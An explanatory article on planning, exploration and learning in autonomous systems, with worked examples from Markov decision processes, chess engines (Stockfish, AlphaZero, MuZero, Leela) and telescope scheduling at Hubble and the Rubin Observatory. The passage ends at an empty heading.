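# Autonomous planning, exploration and learning in existing AI systems: from chess engines to telescope scheduling and robots

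## What an autonomous agent has to do

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding each step. The label covers chess engines, telescope schedulers, spacecraft, driverless cars, household robots, and programs that use a large language model (a neural network trained on text) to make decisions while writing software for hours. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "agent". Companies also define it differently, with OpenAI emphasizing getting tasks done independently for a user and Anthropic emphasizing a language model's control over its own process and tools.

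An older and broader definition works better for comparing machines this different. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation* (Koenig, Chan and colleagues) describes an agent as a system that receives observations and executes actions, much like a feedback controller, and counts a thermostat as one. A thermostat and a Mars rover then differ in how much work happens between observation and action, and in how much of that work people did in advance.

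### The loop

A hospital delivery robot is carrying a parcel to a ward at the far end of the building, and its sensors show that it is beside the lift. Its software uses a stored map to predict where each possible move would lead, scores the predicted results by travel time and picks the move with the best score. The robot makes that move and checks its sensors again. If a bed blocks the corridor, the software predicts and scores the possible moves again from the new position. Over the weeks, it may also correct the travel times in the map. The full cycle is to observe, predict, evaluate, choose, act, observe again and learn. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop when the result of each action feeds into the next decision without a person in between.

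The robot's map is its model of the environment. A model is whatever a system uses to predict the result of an action, whether people wrote it or the system learned it. Planning is working out a sequence of actions before taking them, by predicting what each would lead to. Evaluation is judging how good a state, an action or a finished result is. Execution is carrying out the chosen actions, watching what happens and recovering when something goes wrong. A robot can plan well but execute badly, for instance by picking the right door and then failing to turn the handle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI systems against human abilities, similarly treats producing an output, such as a movement or a mouse click, as partly separable from deciding which output to produce.

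Some systems don't predict anything when they act. They follow a policy, which is a rule or network that maps a situation to an action. A policy can be as small as "if something is within half a metre, stop" or as large as a neural network with billions of parameters. Lassiter and Bent describe a long-standing division between deliberative designs, which reason over an internal representation of the world, and reactive designs, which apply condition-action rules. Reactive designs respond at once but cannot adapt to a situation that nobody anticipated. A delivery robot would benefit from both, using a reflex for braking and a planner for the route.

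### Planning which actions, scheduling when

Scheduling means deciding when to do known tasks, and with what resources, under constraints. Koenig and colleagues class it as part of planning. The clearest account of how the two differ is *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, in which Smith, Frank and Jónsson of NASA's Ames Research Center work through the example of a spacecraft travelling to a distant planet.

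Suppose the craft has to photograph an asteroid. It must point a calibrated camera at the asteroid, and to calibrate the camera it must first point it at a calibration target. The craft therefore has to turn to the target, calibrate the camera, turn to the asteroid and take the picture. These four actions aren't given in advance, and their number can't be known before planning. The planner can find the sequence by searching forward from the present state, trying every permitted action, or backward from the goal, identifying an action that would achieve it and then what that action requires.

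If the same craft has a list of approved observations, it faces a scheduling problem. The tasks are already given, and the difficulty is fitting them together. Each turn between targets can take up to 30 minutes, fuel is limited, and how fast the craft recharges depends on where its solar panels face. The order of the observations therefore determines how many fit.

Smith and colleagues distinguish planning from scheduling by the structure of the choices. Scheduling involves a small, fixed set of choices, whereas in planning one choice opens up others, and the number of actions needed is usually unknown at the start. They reject the common shorthand that scheduling is just planning with the actions already chosen, because a scheduler often has to choose among instruments or ways of doing a step, or decide whether to include an optional set-up step. The spacecraft problem has features of both,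 and when they wrote in 1999 neither field had good tools for it. Most planners of the time could not represent durations or fuel, and most schedulers could not handle the choice of actions.

The distinction matters for judging autonomy. A system may arrange observations supplied by astronomers better than any person could, but the astronomers still decided what was worth observing.

### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

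So far every action has done what it was supposed to do. Smith and colleagues add a camera with a sticky shutter, which sometimes fails to open. The standard mathematical description of decisions under this kind of uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states *s*, each describing the situation as far as it matters for the decision;
- a set of actions *a*;
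- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- rewards R(s, a, s′), a number for how good that step was;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Koenig and colleagues also list the assumptions that the agent always knows which state it is in and that it knows the probabilities.

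Rewards describe single steps, and an agent that looked only at the next one would do badly. Driving to the charging dock delivers no parcels, but a robot with a full battery is well placed to deliver many. The value function V(s) captures this. It is the total discounted reward to be expected from state *s* onward. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

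V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The bracket adds the reward for one step to the discounted value of the state it leads to. The sum averages the bracket over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. The equation thus reduces planning over the whole future to a one-step calculation, provided that the values of the next states are known.

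Suppose the sticky shutter opens nine times in ten, a picture earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, a failed attempt earns nothing and leaves the craft in the same state, and γ is 0.9. The value of being ready to shoot is then V = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.989. V appears on both sides because the craft returns to the same state after a failure. With many states there are many such equations, and value iteration solves them by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand sides until the values stop changing noticeably. The best policy then takes the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

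Two difficulties limit where this method works. The first is the number of states. Smith and colleagues point out that 50 on-off switches produce 2⁵⁰ states, more than a quadrillion, so practical systems have to approximate the value function or look at only a small part of the state space. The second is that sensors are noisy and incomplete, so the agent can't be certain which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent has only a probability for each possible state, and its policy has to assign an action to every such set of probabilities. There are infinitely many of these sets, which makes finding an exact solution far slower.

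### When it pays to explore

The Bellman equation assumes that the probabilities and rewards are known, but a machine in a new building starts without them. Exploration means taking an action for the information it will provide as well as its immediate payoff, while exploitation means using what has worked best so far. The terms are also used more loosely in computing, where a search program "explores" when it tries an unpromising candidate solution. That uses only computer time, whereas an agent explores by acting in the world, where its actions can go wrong.

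Suppose the delivery robot knows a route that takes 10 minutes. A route through a corridor missing from its map is equally likely to take 6 or 16 minutes. The time is the same every day, so one trip would show which it is. The expected time of that trip is ½ × 6 + ½ × 16 = 11 minutes, one minute longer than the known route, so a robot that optimised only its next delivery would never try the corridor.

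Trying the corridor can save time on later deliveries. If it turns out fast, each later trip takes 4 minutes less, and if it turns out slow, the robot goes back to the old route and loses no more time. The average saving is 2 minutes per repeat trip, so with *n* repeat trips the trial saves 2n − 1 minutes on average, after subtracting the minute it loses on average on the first trip. A fifty-fifty chance of one repeat trip is enough to break even. If one repeat is certain, the two trips take 19 minutes on average with the trial, compared with 20 by the old route. Ten trips take 83 minutes on average instead of 100.

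The Bellman equation gives the same answer once the state includes what the robot has learned about the corridor. Suppose each minute carries a reward of −1 and γ is the probability that there will be another trip. At γ = 0.9, which means nine further trips on average, the value is −60 if the corridor is known to be fast and −100 if it is known to be slow. Trying the corridor is worth −11 + 0.9 × (½ × −60 + ½ × −100) = −83, compared with −100 for never trying it. Trying it is the better choice whenever γ is above ⅓, which corresponds to an average of more than half a further trip.

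Real corridors have busy and quiet hours, so a robot would need several trials to learn whether a corridor is usually slow or was just busy that day. More seriously, the example assumes that a bad outcome wastes only six minutes. A rover that tries a doubtful slope and tips over has no later trips to make up for the loss. This is one reason designers of expensive or dangerous machines tend to have them explore in simulation, or forbid exploration.

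### Learning before use and learning in use

A system can learn from data before deployment or from its own experience while it operates. To count as learning, it must retain something that improves later decisions. A robot that drives around the blocked corridor has not learned if its map is the same afterwards.

Most present systems do nearly all their learning before deployment. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy is learned through trial, error and reward, typically stop learning once deployed. This was workable when the environment hardly changed, was easy to simulate, or the deployment was short. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes the same limitation in language-model agents, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the agent works. Changing the weights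 requires training equipment and new safety tests, and it can erase older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The method in *Learning on the Job* leaves the model frozen and adds an external memory that stores feedback, such as whether a customer accepted the proposed solution. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares adaptation through the text supplied to the model with adaptation through its weights, and the results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses stored experience. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement in which machines log their successes, failures and human takeovers, engineers retrain the policy offline, and the new version is deployed only after passing tests on both new and old tasks. This is closer to repeated learning before use, because the fleet improves from experience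 but no individual robot learns during its shift.

### Five questions for any system

Since "agent" settles so little, it helps to ask the same things of every machine.

- Which of the functions does it perform itself? A system may plan superbly and leave execution to a person, or execute a plan that people wrote.
- Who supplied its model and its score? Smith and colleagues observed that virtually all planners in practical use relied on engineers to write out how each large task breaks into smaller ones. Such planners failed on tasks that the engineers had not foreseen, even when the available actions would have sufficed. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for the principle behind the question: an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge and not on its own perception and learning.
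- How long does it run without help? Clock time alone misleads, since a thermostat runs for years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest comparing the length of the tasks a system completes with what people need for similar ones.
- How wide is its range of tasks? Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from a single speciality, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive work.
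- Does it learn in use, and does it keep what it learns?

A more autonomous system is not necessarily more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated a Waymo driverless car as more autonomous but less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools.

### What would make an agent general

A general autonomous agent is a system that can pursue a wide range of goals over long periods in unfamiliar settings, without people supplying a model of the setting, a measure of success or corrections. People may still state the goal. For example, an agent told to keep the wards supplied in a hospital it had never entered would have to work out what that involves, how to tell whether it was succeeding, and what to do when it was not.

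A general autonomous agent differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) as most definitions describe it. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten areas of cognition. Burnell and colleagues likewise measure systems against a sample of adults across ten faculties. Both standards measure ability, so a system might meet them in tests while a person still picked each task, checked each result and restarted it after each failure. Such a system would not yet be a general autonomous agent.

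Extraordinary skill at one function is not enough either. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) cites a rating of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in any one faculty would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do, though they add that the link between particular faculties and real-world performance still needs empirical work. The delivery robot shows why this expectation is reasonable. If it has a flawless planner but a map without the new corridor, it will always find the best route on that map, which takes 10 minutes. More search will not find the 6-minute route, because the robot has not yet been down the corridor.

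## Chess engines and the programs that learned to plan

A chess program faces few of the delivery robot's problems. The rules determine where each move leads, the program can see the whole position, and a move never fails halfway. Chess is difficult because there are so many possible continuations. A typical position offers about 36 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, produces about 1.7 million positions. A program therefore has to skip most continuations and judge positions long before anyone has won.

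### Alpha-beta search

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores each resulting position in pawns, where +1 means White is better by about one pawn.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +1, +4 | +1 |
| B | 0, skipped, skipped | 0 at most |
| C | +3, −2, skipped | −2 at most |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest score in its row. White should pick the move whose lowest score is highest. This rule is called minimax, and applying it directly requires all nine scores.

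Alpha-beta search finds the same move after scoring only six positions. Move A guarantees White a score of +1, which is called alpha. The first reply to B scores 0, and the other two replies could only lower B's value, so B can't match A and the program drops it without scoring them. Move C looks good after the first reply, but the second scores −2, so the program drops C without scoring the third. In deeper trees, the program also uses beta, the equivalent figure for Black.

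The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had scored the −2 reply to C first, it would have needed only five scores. In a four-move search, perfect ordering would cut the 1.7 million positions to about 2,600. Engines approximate perfect ordering by running a shallow search first and using its results to sort the moves for a deeper one.

### Stockfish: hand-built search, learned evaluation

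Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, still uses alpha-beta search, but it now scores positions differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version, which multiplied features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety by tuned weights and added up the results. This sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a queen and is about to lose its own, so the engine first played out pending captures and checks. It also took shortcuts that are riskier than alpha-beta. In one, it tested what would happen if a player skipped a turn. If the player's position was still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine stopped searching that branch. The shortcut relies on a real move being at least as good as passing,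 which is not true in some endgames.

In August 2020 the Stockfish project added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to the project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by searches of moderate depth. The network thus learned to estimate in one step the evaluation that such a search would produce.

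The design first appeared in programs for shogi (Japanese chess), and it takes advantage of the fact that a single move changes little of the position. The first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the weights for the old square, adds those for the new one, and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Näf's *NNUE* credits this running total, called the accumulator, with making evaluation fast on ordinary processors. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, the network still cut the engine's speed by about half, from 100 million positions per second to 50 million. But the project kept the network, and in 2024 Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation altogether.

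By version 18, Stockfish could search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. Version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in the Stockfish team's measurements, which corresponds to an expected score of about 56% against the older version. The team also reports that Stockfish consistently takes first place in engine championships.

People now write the search, while the evaluation comes entirely from training. Contributors test proposed changes by having versions of the engine play each other. For version 19, the team in effect trained a small, fast network to imitate the evaluations of a large, slow one from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that plans in a different way. The Leela network rescored all of the hundreds of billions of positions used in training.

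### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero uses the same method as AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. The network takes in a position *s* and has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each move *a* a probability P(s, a), a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head is a learned value function that estimates the result for the player to move as a number *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

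Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. Each round of the search, called a simulation, has three steps:

- Starting from the current position, follow moves down the tree built so far until reaching a position that is not yet in it.
- Add that position to the tree and run the network on it.
- Pass the value back up the path, switching its sign at each level because the players alternate, and update the average for every move along the way.

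The program picks moves on the way down with a formula called PUCT. In the version given by Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, it chooses the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found so far for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N(s) is the number that have passed through the position, and *c* is a constant, which Braun set to 1.5. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has had 100 visits:

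| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.173 | 0.323 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

The search follows B. Suppose it finds a strong reply there and values the new position at −0.5. B's average falls from 0.15 to 0.125, the extra visit slightly reduces its bonus, and its total drops to 0.292. C now has the highest total, at 0.301, so the next simulation goes there, which is exploration only in the looser computing sense.

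When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are steadier than averages, because a rarely tried move can have a high average by luck. Silver and colleagues argue that when a neural network scores the positions, averaging over many of them tends to cancel out the network's largest errors, whereas minimax carries those errors up to the top of the tree.

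Self-play turns the search into a teacher. Suppose the policy head gives the three moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but after 800 simulations the visits are 200, 520 and 80. The search has concluded that B is best, and the visit shares of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 become the training target π for the policy head. The result of the finished game, *z*, becomes the target for the value head. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

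(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log P(s, a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets. To keep the games varied, the program adds random noise to the policy at the top of the tree and sometimes plays moves other than the most visited one.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 100-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72. It searched 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Much of AlphaZero's advantage seems to have come from its learned evaluation of positions, since Stockfish, still using alpha-beta search, became the strongest engine again once it had a good neural network for evaluation.

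Braun's much smaller system shows how much search contributes. After two and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, it reached a rating of 1,658 without search, playing the move its policy head ranked highest. The same network reached 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The gap of almost 1,600 points is due to planning alone. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, so they are not comparable with human ratings.

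### MuZero: learning the model as well

AlphaZero's search needs the rules at every step to work out the position that follows each move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, replaces them with three learned functions:

- The representation function *h* turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
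- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function *f* gives the policy and the value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

To plan, MuZero applies *h* once to the current situation, then runs the same kind of tree search with *g* in place of the rules. In training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the actions through *g* for five steps, and adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match the recorded outcomes and the search results. The hidden state only has to hold information that helps predict those three quantities, so it need not look like a chessboard or include irrelevant details such as the background of a video game.

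MuZero's search no longer uses the game's rules to determine where a move leads, which moves are legal or when the game has ended. MuZero still receives the legal moves in the actual position and the score from the environment. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the best earlier system, which learned without planning, on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

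MuZero's learned model helped planning more in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to about 100 times what it had in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy alone already did well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in Atari. Learning a model this way also takes a lot of play. The main Atari experiment used 20 billion video frames, a far easier setting than one where a program must work out an unfamiliar game in a few attempts.

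### The right move, found and then discarded

Leela's tree search happens outside its neural network, but the network also looks ahead to some extent. Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that while the network computes its first move, it represents later moves of the correct continuation, and that these representations affect its choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek asked in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) whether this look-ahead decides what the network plays.

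Sandmann and colleagues fed the activity after each of the network's 15 layers into the policy head, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. They kept only puzzles that the network would finish correctly if given the first move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. In 87.3% the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

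The evidence suggests that the network still looks ahead in these positions, rather than its middle layers finding the right move by luck. A simple classifier reading the network's internal activity identified the winning side's next move after the first with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves. Cutting a single internal connection that carries information from that later move back to the first one made the correct first move less likely, and in 61.6% of cases this had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component.

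Sandmann and colleagues also ran the value head on the positions after the correct move and after the network's chosen move. It gave the correct move the higher chance of winning in 97.0% of cases. The policy head produces its probabilities in a single pass without making this comparison, so the value head's evaluation affects the choice of move only if a search runs the network on the positions that follow.

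A learned preference for safe play seems to override the correct move. The late layers shift probability towards moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by altering activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had solved. The details of the mechanism are still unclear because the causal tests used only one network and "safety" was defined by scores from an old version of Stockfish.

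The network's planning component worked, but it was only one influence on the output. Avoiding sacrifices is sensible in most positions, and the network had apparently learned that habit strongly enough to outweigh a correct calculation in the rare positions where a sacrifice was correct. The training objective was not at fault, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Such positions had probably never come up in training. The complete engine does find the winning moves if it searches long enough, but it needs extra simulations to overcome the policy's poor first guess.

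### When the maze changes after training

Extra search doesn't always make up for a misleading network. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero-type agents to cross an 8×8 grid between opposite corners. Two walls blocked the way, one with a gap on the left and the other with a gap on the right. The researchers then moved the gaps for the test. The planner had a correct model of the new maze, but the policy and value networks still reflected the old one.

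When both gaps switched sides, the standard agent did badly even with a relatively large planning budget. The value network gave high values to squares near the old gap, so the search kept returning there. Bumping into a wall left the agent where it was and carried no penalty, so only the discount factor of 0.95 lowered the estimate. After ten bumps, a path would still keep 60% of its estimated value.

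Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. It always followed the highest estimated value, kept the useful part of its tree from one step to the next, and never revisited a square within the same imagined path. The modified agent solved the inverted mazes with a small budget. The ban on revisiting squares mattered most. Without it, performance fell to nearly zero at every budget tested.

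These agents had an up-to-date map, but their networks had been trained on the old maze. The delivery robot with a missing corridor had the opposite problem, since its judgement was good but its map was out of date. The experiment is a harsh test, because the networks received only the agent's coordinates and could not detect that the walls had moved, whereas a chess network receives the whole board. Still, a search guided by a network depends on that network to decide where to look, and an accurate model does not help with paths that the search never tries. Even the modified agent's networks stayed fixed, so it learned nothing from the new maze and would have to plan around the same errors on every run.

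### What people still supply

People give Stockfish and AlphaZero the rules of the game, which are a perfect model of the environment. MuZero learns its own model, but only by playing in a working copy of the game that people provide. People also set the goal of winning, and the rules determine without error who has won. Every value the networks learn ultimately derives from that result.

Executing a move is trivial for a chess program because the board changes exactly according to the rules. This also makes practice fast enough for self-play. At ten minutes per delivery, a hospital robot would take more than 800 years to make as many deliveries as AlphaZero played games in training.

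None of the main engines changes its network during a match. The learning happens beforehand, and people decide when to train again.

### From games to video compression

MuZero's planning method has also been used outside games. Fortune (2022) reported that the US Air Force had used an open-source version in late 2020 to control radar on a modified U-2 aircraft. Its use at YouTube is better documented. A video encoder must set how strongly to compress each frame while keeping the file within a size limit. If it uses too much data on a quiet opening, too little remains for the action at the end, so the best setting for one frame depends on the frames that follow.

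Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to make these choices. Video compression has no wins or losses to learn from, so they counted a round as a win if the agent beat its own past average on the same video, first on keeping within the size limit and then on picture quality. On 3,062 test clips, the best version needed 6.28% less data than the standard encoder for the same quality. It exceeded the size limit in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard encoder.

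The size of the gain depends on how quality is measured. The 6.28% figure is based on a simple measure of pixel error, which was also used in training. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect what viewers perceive, the saving was 1.88%. The rules of chess define what counts as a win, but here people had to choose a stand-in for what they wanted, and the agent improved most on that stand-in.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic, and one of the researchers told Fortune that the system was in use on most of the site's videos. In training, the agent used tree search, running 200 simulations for each frame. In the published tests, it ran no simulations, because they would take too long for video encoding. Instead, it applied the compression setting to which its policy gave the highest probability.

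## Scheduling telescopes, from Hubble to a learned scheduler

Telescope scheduling is less predictable than chess but more predictable than hospital deliveries. Astronomers can calculate where any star will be throughout the coming year, but they can't predict whether clouds will cover it or a filter will jam. They also request more observing time than there is, so a scheduler has to leave some observations out.

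The Hubble Space Telescope's scheduler assigns observations to specific weeks well in advance. At the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, software chooses targets during the night, as conditions change. In June 2026, a neural network trained on old schedules ran another telescope in Chile, the 4-metre Blanco, for half a night.

### Hubble's schedule repairs

The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore began building its scheduler, Spike, in 1987 and put it to work soon after Hubble's launch in April 1990. The institute had to schedule 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year, according to Johnston's paper *Spike*. Hubble circles the Earth about every 96 minutes, and a typical target is visible for only part of each orbit. The telescope must also avoid stray light and the radiation belts, find guide stars and keep its batteries charged. Astronomers add their own conditions, such as taking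 two exposures at least 90 days apart.

*Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992) reports an estimate that the institute's first scheduling program would have needed over three weeks to schedule one week of observations. The institute therefore split the job between Spike, which assigned observations to weeks, and a second program, which put each week's observations in order and wrote the detailed commands. Controllers sent the commands to Hubble in advance, and it carried them out with little room for change, unlike spacecraft that plan on board.

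Spike represented every constraint as a suitability function, which gives each possible start time a number. Miller and Johnston explain that 0 means forbidden, 1 means normal and values in between mean allowed but undesirable. Spike multiplied the numbers from different constraints, so a week with a suitability of 0.8 for the spacecraft's orientation and 0.5 for stray light would score 0.4, and a zero from any constraint would rule the week out.

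The simplest way to use these numbers is to place the observation with the highest suitability, then the next, and so on. This is fast, but an early choice can take the only week in which some other observation was possible. Hans-Martin Adorf and Mark Johnston built a neural network that did better. It had a row of neurons for each observation and a column for each week, and an active neuron assigned its observation to that week. The network needed no training because the constraints determined the connection strengths. At each step, it picked a row at random and switched the neuron whose state was most inconsistent with its inputs. An extra "guard" neuron in each row pushed the network to schedule every observation.

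Minton and colleagues investigated why the network worked so well. They concluded that it benefited from always having a nearly complete schedule, which made it possible to identify the assignments that clashed. A conventional scheduler builds a partial schedule one piece at a time. They had first suspected that the network's advantage was its random order of search, but a program that searched at random without the network's other features did much worse. They reduced the successful explanation to a rule called min-conflicts, which repeatedly picks any observation that is in conflict and moves it to the time where it conflicts with the fewest others, breaking ties at random.

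### Min-conflicts on four observations

Suppose there are four weeks with room for one observation each. A calibration must come before the picture of a nebula. A comet is visible only in weeks 1 and 2, and a galaxy can be observed in any week. The initial guess puts the calibration and the comet in the same week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | calibration, comet | nebula | galaxy | empty |
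| After the first repair | calibration | comet, nebula | galaxy | empty |
| After the second repair | calibration | comet | galaxy | nebula |

The program picks the comet, which clashes with the calibration in week 1. In week 2 it would clash with the nebula, so the two weeks tie at one conflict each, and the program happens to choose week 2. The schedule still has one conflict, but this one is easier to fix. The program next picks the nebula, which would have one conflict in each of weeks 1, 2 and 3 but none in week 4. It moves the nebula to week 4, and the schedule works.

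A scheduler that placed the calibration, nebula and galaxy observations in weeks 1, 2 and 3 would have no room for the comet. If it then undid its choices in reverse order, it would first move the galaxy observation, which did not cause the problem.

Minton and colleagues tested the rule on a standard puzzle, placing *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. With 1,000 queens, ordinary backtracking found a solution within the move limit in 13% of runs. Min-conflicts solved boards with a million queens in under four minutes on a workstation of the time. It needed about 50 repairs whatever the size of the board, partly because the initial guess left only about 13 of the million queens in conflict.

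Min-conflicts can also get stuck, moving the same few items back and forth. Minton and colleagues often saw this when they used it to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points matched. On large networks with few links it usually failed, and an established backtracking method did better. When each point has only a few neighbours, several colours often look equally good, so counting conflicts gives little guidance.

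### When the plan keeps changing

Min-conflicts ran about ten times faster than the neural network on Hubble's scheduling problem, partly because of a difference in programming language, and it made the network obsolete. Spike usually couldn't schedule every observation without conflicts, because the institute deliberately accepted proposals for about 30% more observing time than Hubble had, so that there would always be something to fill a gap. Spike made an initial guess at a schedule, repaired it for a set amount of time, and then removed observations until no conflicts remained, tending to keep those with high priority.

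Johnston reports that the institute expected about 10% of observing proposals to change after submission, but closer to 100% did. Hubble's main mirror had the wrong shape, and nearly every instrument behaved unexpectedly in some way. By late 1991, the staff had used Spike only once to produce a true long-term schedule. They mostly used it to choose observations about two months ahead.

When plans change, repair works well because it can keep most of the old schedule. Staff could lock some observations in place, force in an urgent one and see what it displaced. *An approach to rescheduling activities based on determination of priority and disruptivity* describes a way to automate part of this by separately scoring how urgently an observation needs a new time and how much moving it would disturb the schedule. In early tests, an exhaustive search for the best new time gave only marginally better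 results than a neural network and took much more computation.

### Rubin's choice of the next target

The Rubin Observatory is photographing the southern sky repeatedly over ten years to record what moves, brightens or fades. The survey began on the night of 29 June 2026, according to the observatory's *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update -> Start of LSST* (2026). In its announcement the next day, the observatory put the pace at about a thousand images a night, or roughly one every 40 seconds.

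Jones, Yoachim and colleagues, in *Scheduling the LSST*, describe the program that chooses the targets, the Feature Based Scheduler. It is designed to select a new target every 30 seconds, and it repeats three steps in a closed loop throughout the night:

- Update: read in the state of the telescope, the sky and the weather.
- Request: ask for the best observation that is currently possible.
- Record: add the completed observation to the survey's history, which affects the next request.

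Before the scheduler compares targets, masks remove the parts of the sky where the telescope must not point. One mask covers everything within 30 degrees of the Moon, because pointing closer risks tripping the camera's voltage supply, which takes over half an hour to reset. Others exclude the area directly overhead, where the mount has trouble tracking, and the regions around Venus, Mars and Jupiter.

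The remaining options fall into about ten priority tiers. An observation in a lower tier can go ahead only if no higher tier has a feasible observation. The tiers contain different kinds of task, such as following up an alert from a gravitational-wave detector, repeating a fixed sequence on one of five specially chosen fields, or covering wide areas in pairs of images.

For the wide-area images, the scheduler compares about 1,500 pointings using basis functions, each of which scores one consideration. The main ones favour a short move (astronomers call it a slew), good conditions for detecting faint objects, and areas that have had fewer visits than planned. The scheduler multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With made-up weights, the reward might be

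0.5 × missing visits − 2 × depth lost − 0.1 × seconds of slewing

where "depth lost" is how much worse the conditions are than a perfectly dark sky, in magnitudes, the astronomers' unit of brightness.

| | Pointing A | Pointing B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing visits | 1 | 4 |
| Depth lost | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Slewing time | 5 s | 15 s |
| Reward | −0.4 | +0.3 |

The scheduler would choose B, even though the telescope would take three times as long to reach it. If the weight on missing visits were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the rewards would be −0.65 for A and −0.70 for B, and the scheduler would choose A.

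The formula can still produce a bad schedule. After one visit to B, B still needs three more and the telescope no longer has to move, so B's reward rises to 1.3. The scheduler would take the remaining images immediately, which is useless for a survey meant to detect changes over time. One of the basis functions that Jones and colleagues describe can prevent this by enforcing a minimum gap between visits to the same field.

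### A thousand simulated surveys

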